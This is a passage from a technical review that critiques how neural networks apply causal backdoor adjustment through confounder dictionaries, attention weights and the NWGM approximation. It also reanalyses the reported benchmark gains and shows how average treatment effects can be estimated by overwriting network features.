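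The gap depends on how far the logits spread across the values of c. For logits of 1.5 and 0.5, which also average to 1, the exact answer is 0.720, close to 0.731. The approximation is therefore good only when the confounder is weak. In the two-hospital data, averaging the logits of the four true rates gives 0.50 with the opacity feature, which is correct, but 0.25 without it, where the backdoor formula gives 0.30. The ATE is therefore 0.25 instead of 0.20.

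Several papers use linearity to justify NWGM as a whole. Yuan and colleagues argue that the approximation is valid because their similarity score is linear in the background vector. Wang and colleagues use a linear model and call the approximation reasonable because the effect on the outcome comes from both the treatment and the confounder. Yang and colleagues give nearly the same reason. This reason concerns the causal graph and has no bearing on whether a geometric mean is close to an arithmetic one.

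The technique was used earlier in dropout, which switches off random units of a network at each training step. The trained network acts like an ensemble of all its possible sub-networks, and 100 units already give about 10³⁰ of them, too many to average one by one. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) reports that for a single softmax layer, halving the weights gives exactly the renormalised geometric mean of the sub-networks' predictions. For deep networks with nonlinear units, halving the weights only approximates that mean, although it seems to work especially well with piecewise linear units. However, *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* (2016) describes the quality of this approximation in deep networks as largely unknown.

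That caution applies to Xu and colleagues, who call NWGM rigorous. Their network joins the averaged confounder to the image and question features and passes the result through further nonlinear layers, so neither change to the formula is exact. There is also much less practical need to approximate than there was for dropout, because a confounder dictionary has 80, 256 or 2,048 rows to average over, compared with 10³⁰ terms for dropout.

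### With a fixed prior, the average is a bias term

The way these networks use the formula has three problems that even a perfect approximation would not fix. The arguments below are derived from the published formulas, not from experiments.

Zou and colleagues add the confounder to the output of their encoder and simplify the formula to

P(A|do(M)) ≈ softmax(f(m) + E[c])

where E[c] is the average of c. If the weights in that average are a fixed prior P(c), as the backdoor formula requires, then E[c] is one constant vector, the same for every input. Classifiers already have such a constant, the bias term, which is a learned number added to each logit. Training can absorb E[c] by changing the bias. The network with the "adjustment" can represent exactly the same predictions as the network without it, and so the best prediction it can reach is the same too.

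The logits 3 and −1 in the example arise if f(m) = 1 and the confounder adds 2 in one stratum and subtracts 2 in the other. The confounder's average contribution is then zero, so NWGM returns the sigmoid of f(m), or 0.731, as though the confounder did not exist. The exact sum returns 0.611 because averaging over strata that disagree pulls the probability towards one half, an effect that NWGM omits.

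A bias term also cannot turn the observational probabilities into the interventional ones, because it shifts both logits by the same amount and so cannot change the difference between them. In the two-hospital data, the logits of the unadjusted probabilities, 0.62 and 0.18, differ by 2.01, while those of the adjusted probabilities, 0.50 and 0.30, differ by 0.85.

The same problem arises with operations other than addition. If the network multiplies m and c, as in the logit mᵀVc with weight matrix V, averaging over c gives mᵀ(Vc̄), which is an ordinary linear layer applied to m. For any other function f, the output f(m, c̄) is still a function of m with one constant input.

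The best defence of using a constant at prediction time is that it can be enough if the network learned f(m) in the right way. If the analyst first fits f(m) + c with each example's recorded confounder, the network learns the effect of m within strata, and c̄ only sets the baseline. The vector of 0.5s worked this way for recorded gender in the face photographs. On the 1,000 X-rays, an additive classifier fitted with the true hospitals and then averaged by NWGM gives 0.48 and 0.25, much closer to 0.50 and 0.30 than the unadjusted 0.62 and 0.18. But this improvement comes from fitting with the recorded confounder, which the papers with constructed dictionaries do not do.

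### Attention weights in place of the prior

Most of the published networks let the weights on the dictionary rows vary with the input, so they do more than shift a bias. They use attention, which compares a query vector with each row and turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1.

| Method | Source of the weights | Counted prior P(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | features of the object whose class the network predicts | multiplied in |
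| Yang and colleagues | combined features of the person and the surroundings | multiplied in |
| Zou and colleagues | merged vector of image and text | none |
| Xu and colleagues | image vector and, separately, question vector | none |
| Yuan and colleagues | image vector | none |
| Jia and colleagues | no attention, 1/50 for every row | uniform |

Weights that vary with the input avoid the bias-term problem, but weights computed from M have the form P(c|M), which adjustment replaces with P(c). In the two-hospital example, if attention learned the true shares for images with an opacity, 0.8 for Hospital 1 and 0.2 for Hospital 0, the average would again be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

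The papers handle this tension differently. Zou and colleagues compute E[c] with attention weights that depend on f(m), even though they assume m and c are independent. Xu and colleagues describe their attention scores as a learnable estimate of the marginal prior, but the scores change with every image and question, whereas a marginal prior is the same for the whole dataset. Yuan and colleagues describe their weights as an approximation of P(c|m).

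The weights that Wang and colleagues display also cannot come from a single prior, because two of them add up to more than 1. "Stop sign" received a weight of 0.97 for a bus and a person, and "toaster" received 0.75 for a sink and a dining table.

The pairing of attention and NWGM comes from *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), which used them for a different purpose. Its network writes captions for images and weights the regions of a picture differently for each word. To avoid sampling one region at a time, the network feeds the weighted average of the regions into the softmax, and the paper uses NWGM to argue that this approximates the marginal likelihood, the probability of the word averaged over possible regions. The weights are supposed to depend on the image because the aim is to predict the next word from it. The derivation of NWGM works for any weights that add up to 1, so it cannot show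 which weights are right. *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog*, for instance, applies NWGM to a hidden variable weighted by its probability given the dialogue history.

Unusually, Wang and colleagues take the query from the object whose class the network has to predict, reasoning that this object should characterise the prediction. But this gives the classifier information about the answer that does not pass through M. Since the dictionary has a row for every class, the weights could in principle single out the row of the correct class, and the network could then predict the label while ignoring M.

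The published examples are less extreme. In one with a person and a tennis racket, where the racket is the object to predict, "baseball bat" received the highest weight, 0.78. That is the wrong class, but it still indicates to the classifier that the object is sports equipment. The more information the query provides about the object, the less the features of M have to learn during training, and those features are the part that Wang and colleagues later use in other tasks.

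Wang and colleagues raise a related objection to other networks. They advise against adding their features early to models that use self-attention, in which the parts of an input weight one another, because self-attention implicitly applies the observational probability and so contradicts causal intervention. Unlike self-attention, the attention over their dictionary takes its values from the whole dataset, but its weights still depend on the current picture.

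Keeping the counted prior, as Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues do, does not restore the formula. Each row then has the weight λ_c(m) P(c), where λ_c(m) is the attention weight. Bayes' rule turns a prior into a posterior in the same way:

P(c|m) ∝ P(m|c) P(c)

An attention weight is high where the row resembles the input, so it acts like P(m|c), and multiplying it by P(c) gives something like an unnormalised P(c|m). The multiplied weights also no longer add up to 1. With 256 equally common clusters they add up to 1/256, though the next layer can learn to rescale the result.

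*Causality is all you need* (2023) estimates the expected confounder as Attention(Z, X, X), where Z is the confounder and X the input. If the arguments are in the usual order of query, keys and values, the network averages vectors from the input rather than entries from the confounder dictionary, and the confounder only determines the weights.

*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* claims that attention between an image and trainable prompts is statistically equivalent to backdoor adjustment. The paper splits the attention matrix into components of different strength, assumes that the strong ones carry causal features and the weak ones noise, and equates the sum of the strong components with the average over the confounder values c. It states that this equality holds only if the learned representation matches the causal features perfectly, and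 calls it an ideal target.

The assumption that strong features are causal is a problem, because a confounder matters precisely when it leaves a strong pattern. In the paper's own experiment, colour was a strong but spurious feature. Raising the share of white trucks in the training data from 0.75 to 0.9 increased accuracy for trucks by 4.2% on test data with the same bias but reduced it by 21% on unbiased test data.

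There is a good reply to the objection about weights. Backdoor adjustment fixes the weights but allows the confounder's contribution to differ from input to input. A weight λ_c(m) can be read as part of that contribution:

Σ_c λ_c(m) c P(c) = Σ_c P(c) g(m,c), with g(m,c) = λ_c(m) c

The right-hand side is an average over the fixed prior, as the formula requires, and m and c interact in the averaged term. The same trick works without a counted prior if we treat every row as equally common and multiply λ_c(m) by the number of rows. On this reading, attention measures how much a given background matters for a given image. Yang and colleagues explain their weights similarly, as the importance of each row after it interacts with the features. They also trained a version without these weights, which is relevant to the bias-term argument, and its results appear with the other measured gains below.

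The algebra in the reply is right, but it leaves open whether the network's average equals P(A|do(M)). The two are equal only if the prediction for each row c, before averaging, equals the rate P(A|M,c) in the corresponding stratum, which depends on how the network learns these predictions. The network's output shows only the total, and the same total can come from an input-dependent prior or an input-dependent effect.

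### Fitting the average to confounded pairs

According to Liu and colleagues, researchers in these papers usually first identify the confounder and its distribution, then use backdoor adjustment to build an estimator of P(A|do(M)), and finally train the model by maximum likelihood, making the recorded labels as probable as possible. Wang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and Jia and colleagues all train the averaged prediction this way, using the label of each training example.

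Let q(a|m) be the averaged prediction, however the network computes it. Among training examples with the representation m, a share P(a|m) has the label a, so the average loss on them is

−Σ_a P(a|m) log q(a|m)

By Gibbs' inequality, this expression has its minimum at q(a|m) = P(a|m), regardless of the internal structure of q. With more examples and a more flexible network, the averaged prediction gets closer to the observational probability, even if the output is labeled "do".

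In the two-hospital data, the loss on images with an opacity is

−0.62 log q − 0.38 log(1 − q)

The expected cross-entropy is 0.664 at q = 0.62 and 0.693 at q = 0.50, so training penalises the network for giving the correct interventional answer. Suppose the network has two dictionary rows, each with a prior of one half. If it started with the true rates of the two hospitals, 0.7 and 0.3, its average would be 0.50, and training would push the average up to 0.62. The network could reach that average with rates of 0.82 and 0.42, 0.62 and 0.62, or any other pair that averages 0.62, but none of these pairs describes the hospitals. Computing the sum exactly doesn't prevent this. If the confounder adds 2 to the logit in one stratum and subtracts 2 in the other, the network only has to set f(m) to about 1.08 to reach 0.62.

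Fitting with the recorded hospital and averaging afterwards avoids this, because the loss for each X-ray, −log P(a|m,c), then depends only on the prediction for the hospital that took it, and the loss is lowest when the predictions equal the four true rates. *High Dimensional Causal Inference with Variational Backdoor Adjustment* uses triplets of M, A and c because P(A|M,c) can be learned only from cases where all three are known. A network given only M and A has no information about which stratum a case belongs to, so no calculation inside it can separate the strata's rates.

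Random pairing gives the same result. Suppose each X-ray keeps its label but gets a randomly drawn hospital. Among images with an opacity that are now tagged "Hospital 1", 62% have the pneumonia label, and the same is true for "Hospital 0". A classifier trained on these data learns to ignore the tag and predict 0.62. Step 3 in the method of Sui and colleagues does this to graphs, since a trivial vector from a random graph carries no information about the label. A correct answer is still possible on their synthetic test data because the label is defined as the type of the causal part, such as a "house" shape. Once the attention module has isolated that part, P(A|M) and P(A|do(M)) are equal, so no confounding is left to adjust for. Random pairing can help the network isolate the causal part by making the trivial part useless for prediction, but the correct answer comes from the separation.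 If the label also depends on a hidden common cause, as it does on the hospital, separating the parts is not enough.

In practice, networks never reach the minimum of the loss, because they have limited capacity and data and researchers stop training early. The architecture can therefore influence which solution a network finds, and a dictionary may act as a useful form of regularisation. But this benefit depends on the network's failure to fit its training data, so it should shrink with larger networks and more data, whereas proper adjustment gets more accurate as data accumulate. Imperfect training also doesn't explain why the solution would be near 0.50 rather than some other value.

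Because training changes the representation M along with the classifier, the network could also learn an M that is free of the confounder. But maximum likelihood favors an M that reveals the hospital, because such an M predicts the training labels better.

A stronger reply is that other training objectives can keep a network from learning P(A|M). Jia and colleagues penalise the information that the lesion features share with the artefact features. If the penalty succeeds and the artefact features capture the whole confounder, then M is independent of C, so P(c|M) equals P(c). P(A|M) then already equals P(A|do(M)), and the average over 50 vectors has nothing to correct. If the penalty fails, the argument above still applies to the average. Xu and colleagues add a learned instrument, which is meant to handle unobserved confounders, and an objective that pulls the network's ordinary prediction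 towards its adjusted one. Since the main objective trains the final output on the recorded labels, that extra objective supplies no independent evidence about P(A|do(M)).

Some dictionaries would allow the correct order of work with almost no extra effort. Yang and colleagues assign every training photograph to one scene cluster, which is in effect a recorded value of c. They could train the classifier on each photograph with its own cluster and average over the clusters only when predicting. The problems already described for recorded confounders and scene clusters would remain, but the average would at least be over rates that the data had determined.

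## Measured gains and where they come from

Papers that use a confounder dictionary almost always report higher scores than their baselines. But a network with a dictionary also has more parameters, receives more information and often trains under different settings, and any of these could raise its score.

The calculations in the previous section give two predictions that help distinguish these explanations. A network that averages the dictionary with a fixed prior should perform like an ordinary network. A method that actually removes confounding should help most on out-of-distribution tests and slightly reduce accuracy on in-distribution ones.

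### Splitting up the gain on ordinary benchmarks

The paper with the most complete set of controls, by Wang and colleagues (2020), is also one of the oldest. Newer models have long since overtaken the captioning and question-answering networks it used, but its comparisons are still informative.

The experiment compared three feature extractors. The first learned only to name each object. The second also learned to predict the other objects in the picture, using the ordinary conditional probability P(A|M). The third made the same prediction using the dictionary and attention. Each set of features was then appended to standard object-detector features, and existing networks were trained on the result. CIDEr-D, the captioning score, measures how well the word sequences in a generated caption match those in human-written captions, with more weight on rare sequences.

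| Features | Captioning, Up-Down | Captioning, AoANet | Questions, Up-Down (%) | Questions, MCAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector features | 122.3 | 126.0 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
| + naming objects | 125.9 | 128.0 | 64.5 | 67.2 |
| + predicting other objects from P(A\|M) | 127.5 | 128.6 | 64.7 | 67.4 |
| + full method | 130.5 | 131.6 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Full method, counted prior without attention | – | 128.9 | – | 67.2 |
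| Full method, random dictionary | – | 127.5 | – | 66.9 |
| Full method, no collider screening | – | 131.5 | – | 67.7 |

The full method beat the standard features by 8.2 points in captioning with Up-Down and by 0.6 points in question answering with MCAN. Its advantage over ordinary context prediction accounts for between a third and a half of each gain. The rest came from appending a second set of trained features, a step that needs no causal argument.

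The counted-prior version is closest to the backdoor formula because it weights each dictionary entry by its frequency in the dataset. It scored 0.3 above ordinary context prediction in captioning and 0.2 below it in question answering, as the bias-term argument implies.

The improvement therefore came with the attention weights, which depart from the formula. Because the attention query gives the classifier some information about the answer, M may not have to store as much about the surroundings. M could then describe the object itself more cleanly, which would be useful but is a different mechanism from averaging over P(c). Taking the query from M instead would help to decide whether this explains the gain, but the reported ablations don't include that experiment. Screening for colliders made almost no difference.

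The validation set for question answering has 214,354 questions, so sampling error shifts accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Differences between training runs can be larger, and the paper reports one figure per setting.

These benchmarks also cannot test deconfounding directly. The test photographs come from the same collection as most of the training photographs. The captioning and question-answering networks also learn from recorded labels by ordinary maximum likelihood, so they can relearn whatever the features leave out.

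The best evidence for Wang and colleagues' interpretation is a test of object hallucination, the share of captions that mention an object missing from the picture. With AoANet, the share was 12.6% for the standard features, 9.5% after adding the object-naming features, 10.4% with ordinary context prediction and 8.8% with the full method. Ordinary context prediction, which learns which objects go together, made the network mention more absent objects than object naming alone did, and the full method reversed this. The 1.6-point drop from ordinary context prediction to the full method amounts to about 80 of the 5,000 test captions, more than chance would easily produce. With Up-Down, however, ordinary context prediction reduced hallucination from 12.0% to 11.2%, so the harm from learning co-occurrences appeared only with AoANet.

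### What a random dictionary controls for

In the table above, the random dictionary scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary context prediction in captioning and 0.5 points lower in question answering. Xu and colleagues ran the same control on three datasets of questions about medical images. Their full model combines the dictionary with their learned instrument for unobserved confounders.

| Version | VQA-RAD (%) | SLAKE (%) | PathVQA (%) |
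|---|---|---|---|
| Neither module | 78.3 | 83.0 | 59.9 |
| Dictionary only | 80.9 | 85.8 | 63.9 |
| Instrument only | 81.4 | 85.2 | 61.1 |
| Both, with random dictionaries | 76.5 | 83.6 | 59.4 |
| Both | 82.5 | 88.6 | 66.4 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that meaningful dictionary entries matter for stable causal adjustment. The table supports the part about meaningful entries, but the random dictionaries also lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.9 points relative to the version with only the instrument. A neutral control for extra parameters would leave accuracy about the same, since a network can learn to ignore a useless input. A control that lowers accuracy makes the real dictionary look better by comparison.

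A dictionary can also be informative without representing a confounder. Half of the dictionary used by Xu and colleagues consists of frequent medical terms from the training questions, such as organs and symptoms, encoded by a network pretrained on biomedical literature. The other half consists of clusters of image regions that show disease. Looking up the entries most similar to the current image and question may help a model answer simply because they supply relevant medical information. A control would use a dictionary of equally informative vectors that nobody regards as confounders.

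CONTA is a 2020 method for weakly supervised segmentation, in which a network learns to outline objects from labels that only name the classes in each picture. It uses a dictionary of each class's average outline as a context prior. In a published review for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020), a reviewer asked for evidence that this prior helped more than another simple way of supplying semantic information.

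With one baseline, CONTA raised the mean overlap between predicted and true outlines from 64.3% to 66.1%. Giving the network the stored class outlines without weighting them for each image lowered the overlap to 63.6%. As in the captioning experiment, the benefit depended on weights that vary with the input.

### How VCR-OOD tests changed associations

Since 2025, some papers have added tests in which the suspected shortcut no longer works. Zou and colleagues built two such tests from VCR, a dataset of 290,000 questions about film scenes, each with four candidate answers.

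They first checked that the shortcuts exist. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. R2C, an older network for this task, chose the right answer for 36.9% of the questions that share words with their correct answer and for 31.3% of the others. The gap was much wider when it chose reasons, at 44.4% against 30.9%. Word frequency mattered less, with 29.6% accuracy for answers containing common words and 27.9% for the rest.

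The first test set, VCR-OOD-QA, targets the wording of questions:

1. Remove every example in which the question shares a word with the correct answer, or in which the question and answer together share a word with the correct reason.
2. Group the remaining questions by their verb.
3. Within each group, count the verbs or nouns in the correct answers, and split the examples into frequent and rare at the frequency of the middle-ranked word.
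4. Keep only a limited number of the frequent examples, chosen at random.

This leaves 1,045 questions. The second test set, VCR-OOD-VA, applies the same steps to groups defined by the objects in the image and has 1,687 questions. Both use the same 10,000 randomly selected training examples.

MSGT, the strongest baseline overall, scored 72.2% on the ordinary VCR questions and 37.7% on VCR-OOD-QA. It trained on over 212,000 questions for the ordinary test but only 10,000 for VCR-OOD-QA. The experiments do not include a network trained on the 10,000 examples and tested on ordinary questions, so it is unknown how much of the drop comes from changed associations and how much from scarce data.

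The table shows MSGT's accuracy with and without Zou and colleagues' two additions: the dictionary and an extra loss on examples with a randomly substituted image.

| Test | Baseline (%) | Dictionary only (%) | Substituted-image loss only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCR-OOD-QA, answer | 37.7 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.2 |
| VCR-OOD-QA, reason | 38.1 | 38.3 | 36.3 | 40.3 |
| VCR-OOD-VA, answer | 46.5 | 47.0 | 46.3 | 47.3 |
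| VCR-OOD-VA, reason | 35.1 | 35.6 | 38.6 | 40.3 |

How much the dictionary helps depends heavily on the row and on what else is in the model. On its own, it added 3.5 points in the first row and half a point or less in the other three. Added to a model that already used the substituted-image loss, it contributed 0.3, 4.0, 1.0 and 1.7 points.

### Sampling error on about a thousand questions

If a network has a true accuracy p, its measured accuracy on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.377 and n = 1,045 this is 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 3 points either way. For the other test set, which has 1,687 questions, the margin is about 2.4 points.

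The gain of 3.5 points in the first row corresponds to about 37 questions. If the errors of the two networks were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be 2.1 points and the 95% interval would run from −0.7 to 7.7. But both networks answered the same questions, which usually makes the comparison more precise. The gain passes the usual 5% significance threshold if exactly one network was right on fewer than about 350 questions, a third of the test. Zou and colleagues do not report this number, though they could easily count it from the saved predictions. The scores for the substituted-image loss alone and for both additions together differ by 0.3 points, or three questions.

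Unlike the other scores, the combined scores also benefit from tuning on the test questions. Zou and colleagues tried several weights for the substituted-image loss and compared them on the same questions used for the reported results. The last column of the table gives each score at its own best weight, 42.2% for answers at a weight of 3 and 40.3% for reasons at a weight of 4. Choosing weights this way inflates the scores, and more so on a small test.

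The substituted-image loss is meant to penalise the network for neglecting the picture. But the published formula is the ordinary cross-entropy for the correct answer, computed with the wrong picture and added with a positive weight, so minimising it rewards the network for finding the correct answer without the right image. If the code follows the formula, this loss teaches the network to rely on text, yet on the first row it raised accuracy by 4.2 points, more than the dictionary did. Gains of this size on VCR-OOD are therefore weak evidence for the causal explanation of the method that produced them.

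On the ordinary VCR questions, adding the whole method lowered the accuracy of MSGT from 72.2% to 71.3% for answers and from 73.6% to 72.9% for reasons. The validation set has about 26,000 questions, so the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.4 points, and the drop is better established than the gain in the first row. Successful adjustment should slightly lower in-distribution accuracy, as the two-hospital example showed, but a regulariser or an unhelpful extra loss term might also do so.

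### A medical test with new answer frequencies

SLAKE-CP is a new split of the medical question dataset SLAKE in which answer frequencies differ between the training and test sets. Xu and colleagues reached 52.9% on it, with a spread of 0.6 points. DeCoCT, the best earlier method, reached 49.2%, and one older network fell to 29.1%.

This is a large improvement over an ordinary network from 2022 or earlier. On the original SLAKE questions, the model of Xu and colleagues scored 88.6% and DeCoCT scored 84.9%. Both models lose 35.7 points when the answer frequencies change, so the gap stays at 3.7 points. DeCoCT was itself designed to reduce reliance on the wording of questions, so the two may be equally robust. But the constant gap gives no sign that the dictionary and the instrument add robustness beyond their general gain in accuracy.

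The ablations that separate the dictionary from the instrument were run only on the ordinary tests, so the contribution of backdoor adjustment is unknown on SLAKE-CP, the one test where the associations change. Testing a version without either module would also show how much of the lead comes from the pretrained medical image and text encoders.

### Whether gains are largest where the bias is strongest

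Some benchmarks group their questions by how misleading the learned association is. A method that removes confounding should gain most on the questions where the association is most misleading.

*Causal-LLaVA* adds attention over object dictionaries to LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, to stop it from reporting objects that are not there. One of its tests, POPE, uses questions about whether a particular object is in the picture. POPE has a random version, a version with questions about objects common in the dataset, and an adversarial version with questions about absent objects that usually accompany those in the picture, such as a chair when the picture shows a table. The adversarial version tests for the bias the method targets.

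| Model | Gain, random objects | Gain, popular objects | Gain, adversarial objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA, 13 billion parameters | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.74 |
| LLaVA 1.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

All nine gains are positive, but each model gains least on adversarial objects. Adversarial questions may be harder to improve on. Even so, the pattern is more consistent with a general improvement in object recognition than with the removal of co-occurrence bias.

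The results by module position support the same conclusion. The 7-billion-parameter baseline hallucinated an object in 33.0% of captions. This fell to 32.7% with the dictionary in the last layer of the language model, 31.9% with it in the projector (the component that passes image features to the language model) and 30.9% with both. The dictionary in the last layer contributed least, although that layer feeds the softmax that predicts the next word and is therefore where the paper's approximation of the backdoor formula applies. The formula would require a static vector, but according to the supplement, the weights depend on the model's hidden state to keep the average from collapsing into one.

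In their 2020 experiments with few training examples, Yue and colleagues measured how much each test image differed from those examples. Their adjustment improved accuracy at every level of similarity. The gains on dissimilar images fit their explanation that pretrained knowledge can mislead. But the association with the background helps on similar images, so the gains there better fit an ensemble effect or a richer description of the image.

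The adjustment helped more on a new domain than on the original one when there were five examples per class, but less when there was one. The networks were pretrained on miniImageNet, a set of everyday object classes, then tested on new miniImageNet classes and on photographs of bird species. With a small network and a linear classifier, the adjustment gained 1.59 points on miniImageNet and 1.81 on birds with five examples per class, and 3.87 and 2.89 with one. A larger network showed the same pattern.

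They also tested whether the adjusted classifier relied on the object. For each prediction, they marked the most influential pixels and measured the share inside a box drawn around the object. For the linear classifier, adjustment raised this share from 29.0% to 29.9% with five examples per class and from 25.2% to 26.7% with one. About seven in ten of the most influential pixels were still outside the box, so by this measure the adjustment hardly changed how much the classifier relied on the background.

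### Weak baselines and changed training settings

Yue and colleagues' adjustment improved average accuracy in all 72 comparisons in their main table, which covers nine learning methods, two networks, two datasets, and one or five examples per class. The gains ranged from 0.34 to 7.90 percentage points, and each accuracy figure is an average over 2,000 tasks.

The largest gains, though, came from a weak starting point. MAML, a method that trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks, gained 5.3 to 7.9 points with five examples per class, but it still did not clearly outperform the unadjusted linear classifier in any of the four settings.

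| Setting, five examples per class | MAML (%) | MAML, adjusted (%) | Linear classifier, unadjusted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, miniImageNet | 70.85 | 76.37 | 76.38 |
| Small network, tieredImageNet | 74.02 | 81.04 | 81.01 |
| Large network, miniImageNet | 73.92 | 79.25 | 79.79 |
| Large network, tieredImageNet | 77.20 | 85.10 | 85.37 |

The adjustment improved the linear classifier by 0.8 to 1.6 points in these settings, and by 2.7 to 3.9 points with one example per class. Yue and colleagues attribute the larger gains to the greater risk of bias when examples are scarce. An ensemble would also help most in that case, so the difference does not favour either explanation.

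A weak baseline also explains the most striking result in *Causal-LLaVA*, a 22.6% increase on the perception part of the MME benchmark. The model with 13 billion parameters rose from 711 to 872 points, but the unmodified 7-billion model had scored 714, so the larger baseline was no better than the smaller one. The increase was 6.0% for the 7-billion model and 0.9% for the newer LLaVA 1.5.

The training settings also differed. For the older LLaVA models, the batch size was doubled in pretraining and the learning rate was halved to accommodate the extra parameters, with defaults kept elsewhere. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell by 2.1 points for each of the older models and 0.7 points for LLaVA 1.5. Part of the older models' larger improvement may therefore come from the new settings. Training the baseline with the same batch size and learning rate would show how much.

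Small design choices mattered more than the theory suggests. In short pretraining runs, two ways of arranging the matrices in the attention module reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object by 1 to 2 percentage points. Two other arrangements cut the share of real objects the model mentioned from 50% to 17%.

### Reproductions

The teams that proposed these methods measured the gains reported here, and none of the figures comes from an independent rerun. Independent reruns matter because even the baselines can be hard to reproduce. Wang and colleagues ran AoANet's official code, with help from its author, and got a captioning score of 128.4, which is 1.4 points below the published 129.8. That shortfall is almost half of the 3.0-point difference between their full method and ordinary context prediction. The reruns of group-balancing methods described earlier also fell well short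 of the published accuracies.

An independent team would have to make several choices that affect the result, such as the size of the dictionary. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at 64 entries and fell with smaller or larger dictionaries. For a true confounder with a fixed set of values, finer strata should do no harm until they become too small for reliable estimates. Here the extra entries seem to have acted as noise in the network's input.

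### Controls that would settle the question

Comparison with a baseline that lacks the module shows that the module helps, but not why. The four papers that use a dictionary of constructed confounder values are on visual commonsense features, VCR-OOD, medical questions and LLaVA. The table lists further controls and which of these papers ran them.

| Control | What it would reveal | Papers that ran it |
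|---|---|---|
| Random vectors in the dictionary | whether the content of the dictionary matters | Wang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues |
| Fixed counted prior in place of attention | whether the average in the formula helps | Wang and colleagues |
| An extra layer, or freely trained vectors, of the same size | whether added parameters explain the gain | none |
| Network without the dictionary, on data with changed associations | whether the dictionary helps under a shift | Zou and colleagues |
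| Repeated runs with and without the dictionary | whether the gain exceeds the variation between runs | none |
| Fitting with each example's own stratum, then averaging | whether the network's average matches the formula | none |
| Data for which P(A\|do(M)) is known | whether the output is the interventional probability | none |

Xu and colleagues do give a spread for their SLAKE-CP scores, but only for the full model and its competitors.

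The last control in the table is the most decisive and needs no new images. A researcher can train the dictionary method as usual on a dataset that records the confounder, but hide those records from the method. The researcher can then compute the correct probabilities from the records with the backdoor formula. A method that works should output these probabilities rather than the observational ones. Accuracy cannot test this, because many different probabilities lead to the same choice of label.

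*Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (2026) presents a method that predicts personality traits from videos. One of its dictionaries holds a vector for every recorded combination of race, gender and age. The paper reports accuracies of 92.11% and 92.90% on two datasets, and improvements of 6.57% and 15.38% in equal opportunity, which measures whether people who have a trait are equally likely to get a positive prediction in every group. Equal opportunity comes closer to testing the causal claim than accuracy does, because it measures whether the prediction still depends on the recorded confounder among people with the same label. But the network weights the dictionary by attention over the video's features. Because the data records each person's group, the researchers could also fit a model first, average its predictions over the groups afterwards,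 and compare the results with the network's predictions.

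## Estimating average treatment effects with learned features

Many researchers who work with learned representations want to estimate an average treatment effect (ATE), but they use the term for two different quantities. One is the effect of a feature inside a network on the network's output, which a researcher can measure by overwriting the feature, without backdoor adjustment. The other is the effect of a treatment in the world, such as the effect of surgery on recovery, when the confounder is visible in an X-ray or described in a patient's file. Estimating the effect of surgery from hospital records depends on backdoor adjustment.

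### Overwriting a feature

Suppose a network reads two features from each of the 1,000 X-rays, the opacity and the letter printed on every image from Hospital 1. It has learned to output

Â = 0.1 + 0.2 × opacity + 0.4 × letter

This reproduces the four pneumonia rates in the data, and with them the confounded difference of 0.44. To isolate the opacity feature, a researcher can:

1. pass an image through the network with the opacity feature set to 1,
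2. pass the same image through again with the feature set to 0, while the later layers compute as usual,
3. subtract the second output from the first and average the differences over many images.

In symbols, for a feature M_j and n images x_i,

ATE = (1/n) Σ_i [Â(x_i; do(M_j = 1)) − Â(x_i; do(M_j = 0))]

The result is 0.20. Overwriting the feature removes the arrow into it, as the do-operator describes. The letter feature keeps the value the image gave it, so no backdoor path is left to block.

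The same procedure gives an effect of 0.40 for the letter. A printed letter cannot make anyone ill, so this feature carries dataset bias. Researchers cannot identify the bias from the size of the effect alone, because the opacity also has an effect and should be kept. They have to know which features ought to be irrelevant. Once they have found the letter feature, setting it to 0.5 for every image gives outputs of 0.50 and 0.30, the backdoor values. However, real networks seldom store a bias in a single feature.

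### Choosing a baseline

Most features vary by degree, so the researcher must choose a baseline value to overwrite them with. Suppose half of the images show an opacity, and a unit has the value 6 for those images and 5 for the rest. The unit adds 0.1 times its value to the output. The table shows how much the output falls when the researcher overwrites the unit.

| Baseline | Images with an opacity | Other images | Average |
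|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Mean value (5.5) | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Value from an image without an opacity (5) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |

The zero baseline makes the unit look very important, although the unit contributes only 0.1 to distinguishing the two kinds of image. The mean baseline gives an average effect of exactly zero, as it does whenever the output is linear in the feature. The third baseline measures what most people want to know, which is how much the unit contributes when there is an opacity, but only if the average is restricted to images with one.

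Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes how language-model researchers use this last kind of baseline in activation patching. They run the model on "The manager" and on "The managers", copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how far the model's preference shifts from "is" to "are". Mueller considers a zero baseline generally unprincipled, except for units whose default value is zero.

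### Attention effects in multimodal models

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, try to reduce object hallucination while a model generates its answer, without retraining it. Their method, CausalMM, runs the model normally and again with overwritten attention weights, either in the image encoder, in the language model or in both. The four baselines are random weights, uniform weights, reversed weights and, for the image encoder only, shuffled weights. For each possible next word, the method replaces the normal logit ℓ with

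ℓ + γ(ℓ − ℓ′)

where ℓ′ is the logit under the overwritten attention and γ sets the strength of the correction. When the researchers intervene on both parts, they add both differences.

Suppose a user asks whether there is a chair in the picture. With normal attention, the logit for "yes" exceeds the logit for "no" by 0.5. With random attention, the difference is 1.5, because the model tends to say "yes" whatever it attends to. With γ = 1, the corrected difference is 0.5 + (0.5 − 1.5) = −0.5, so the answer becomes "no".

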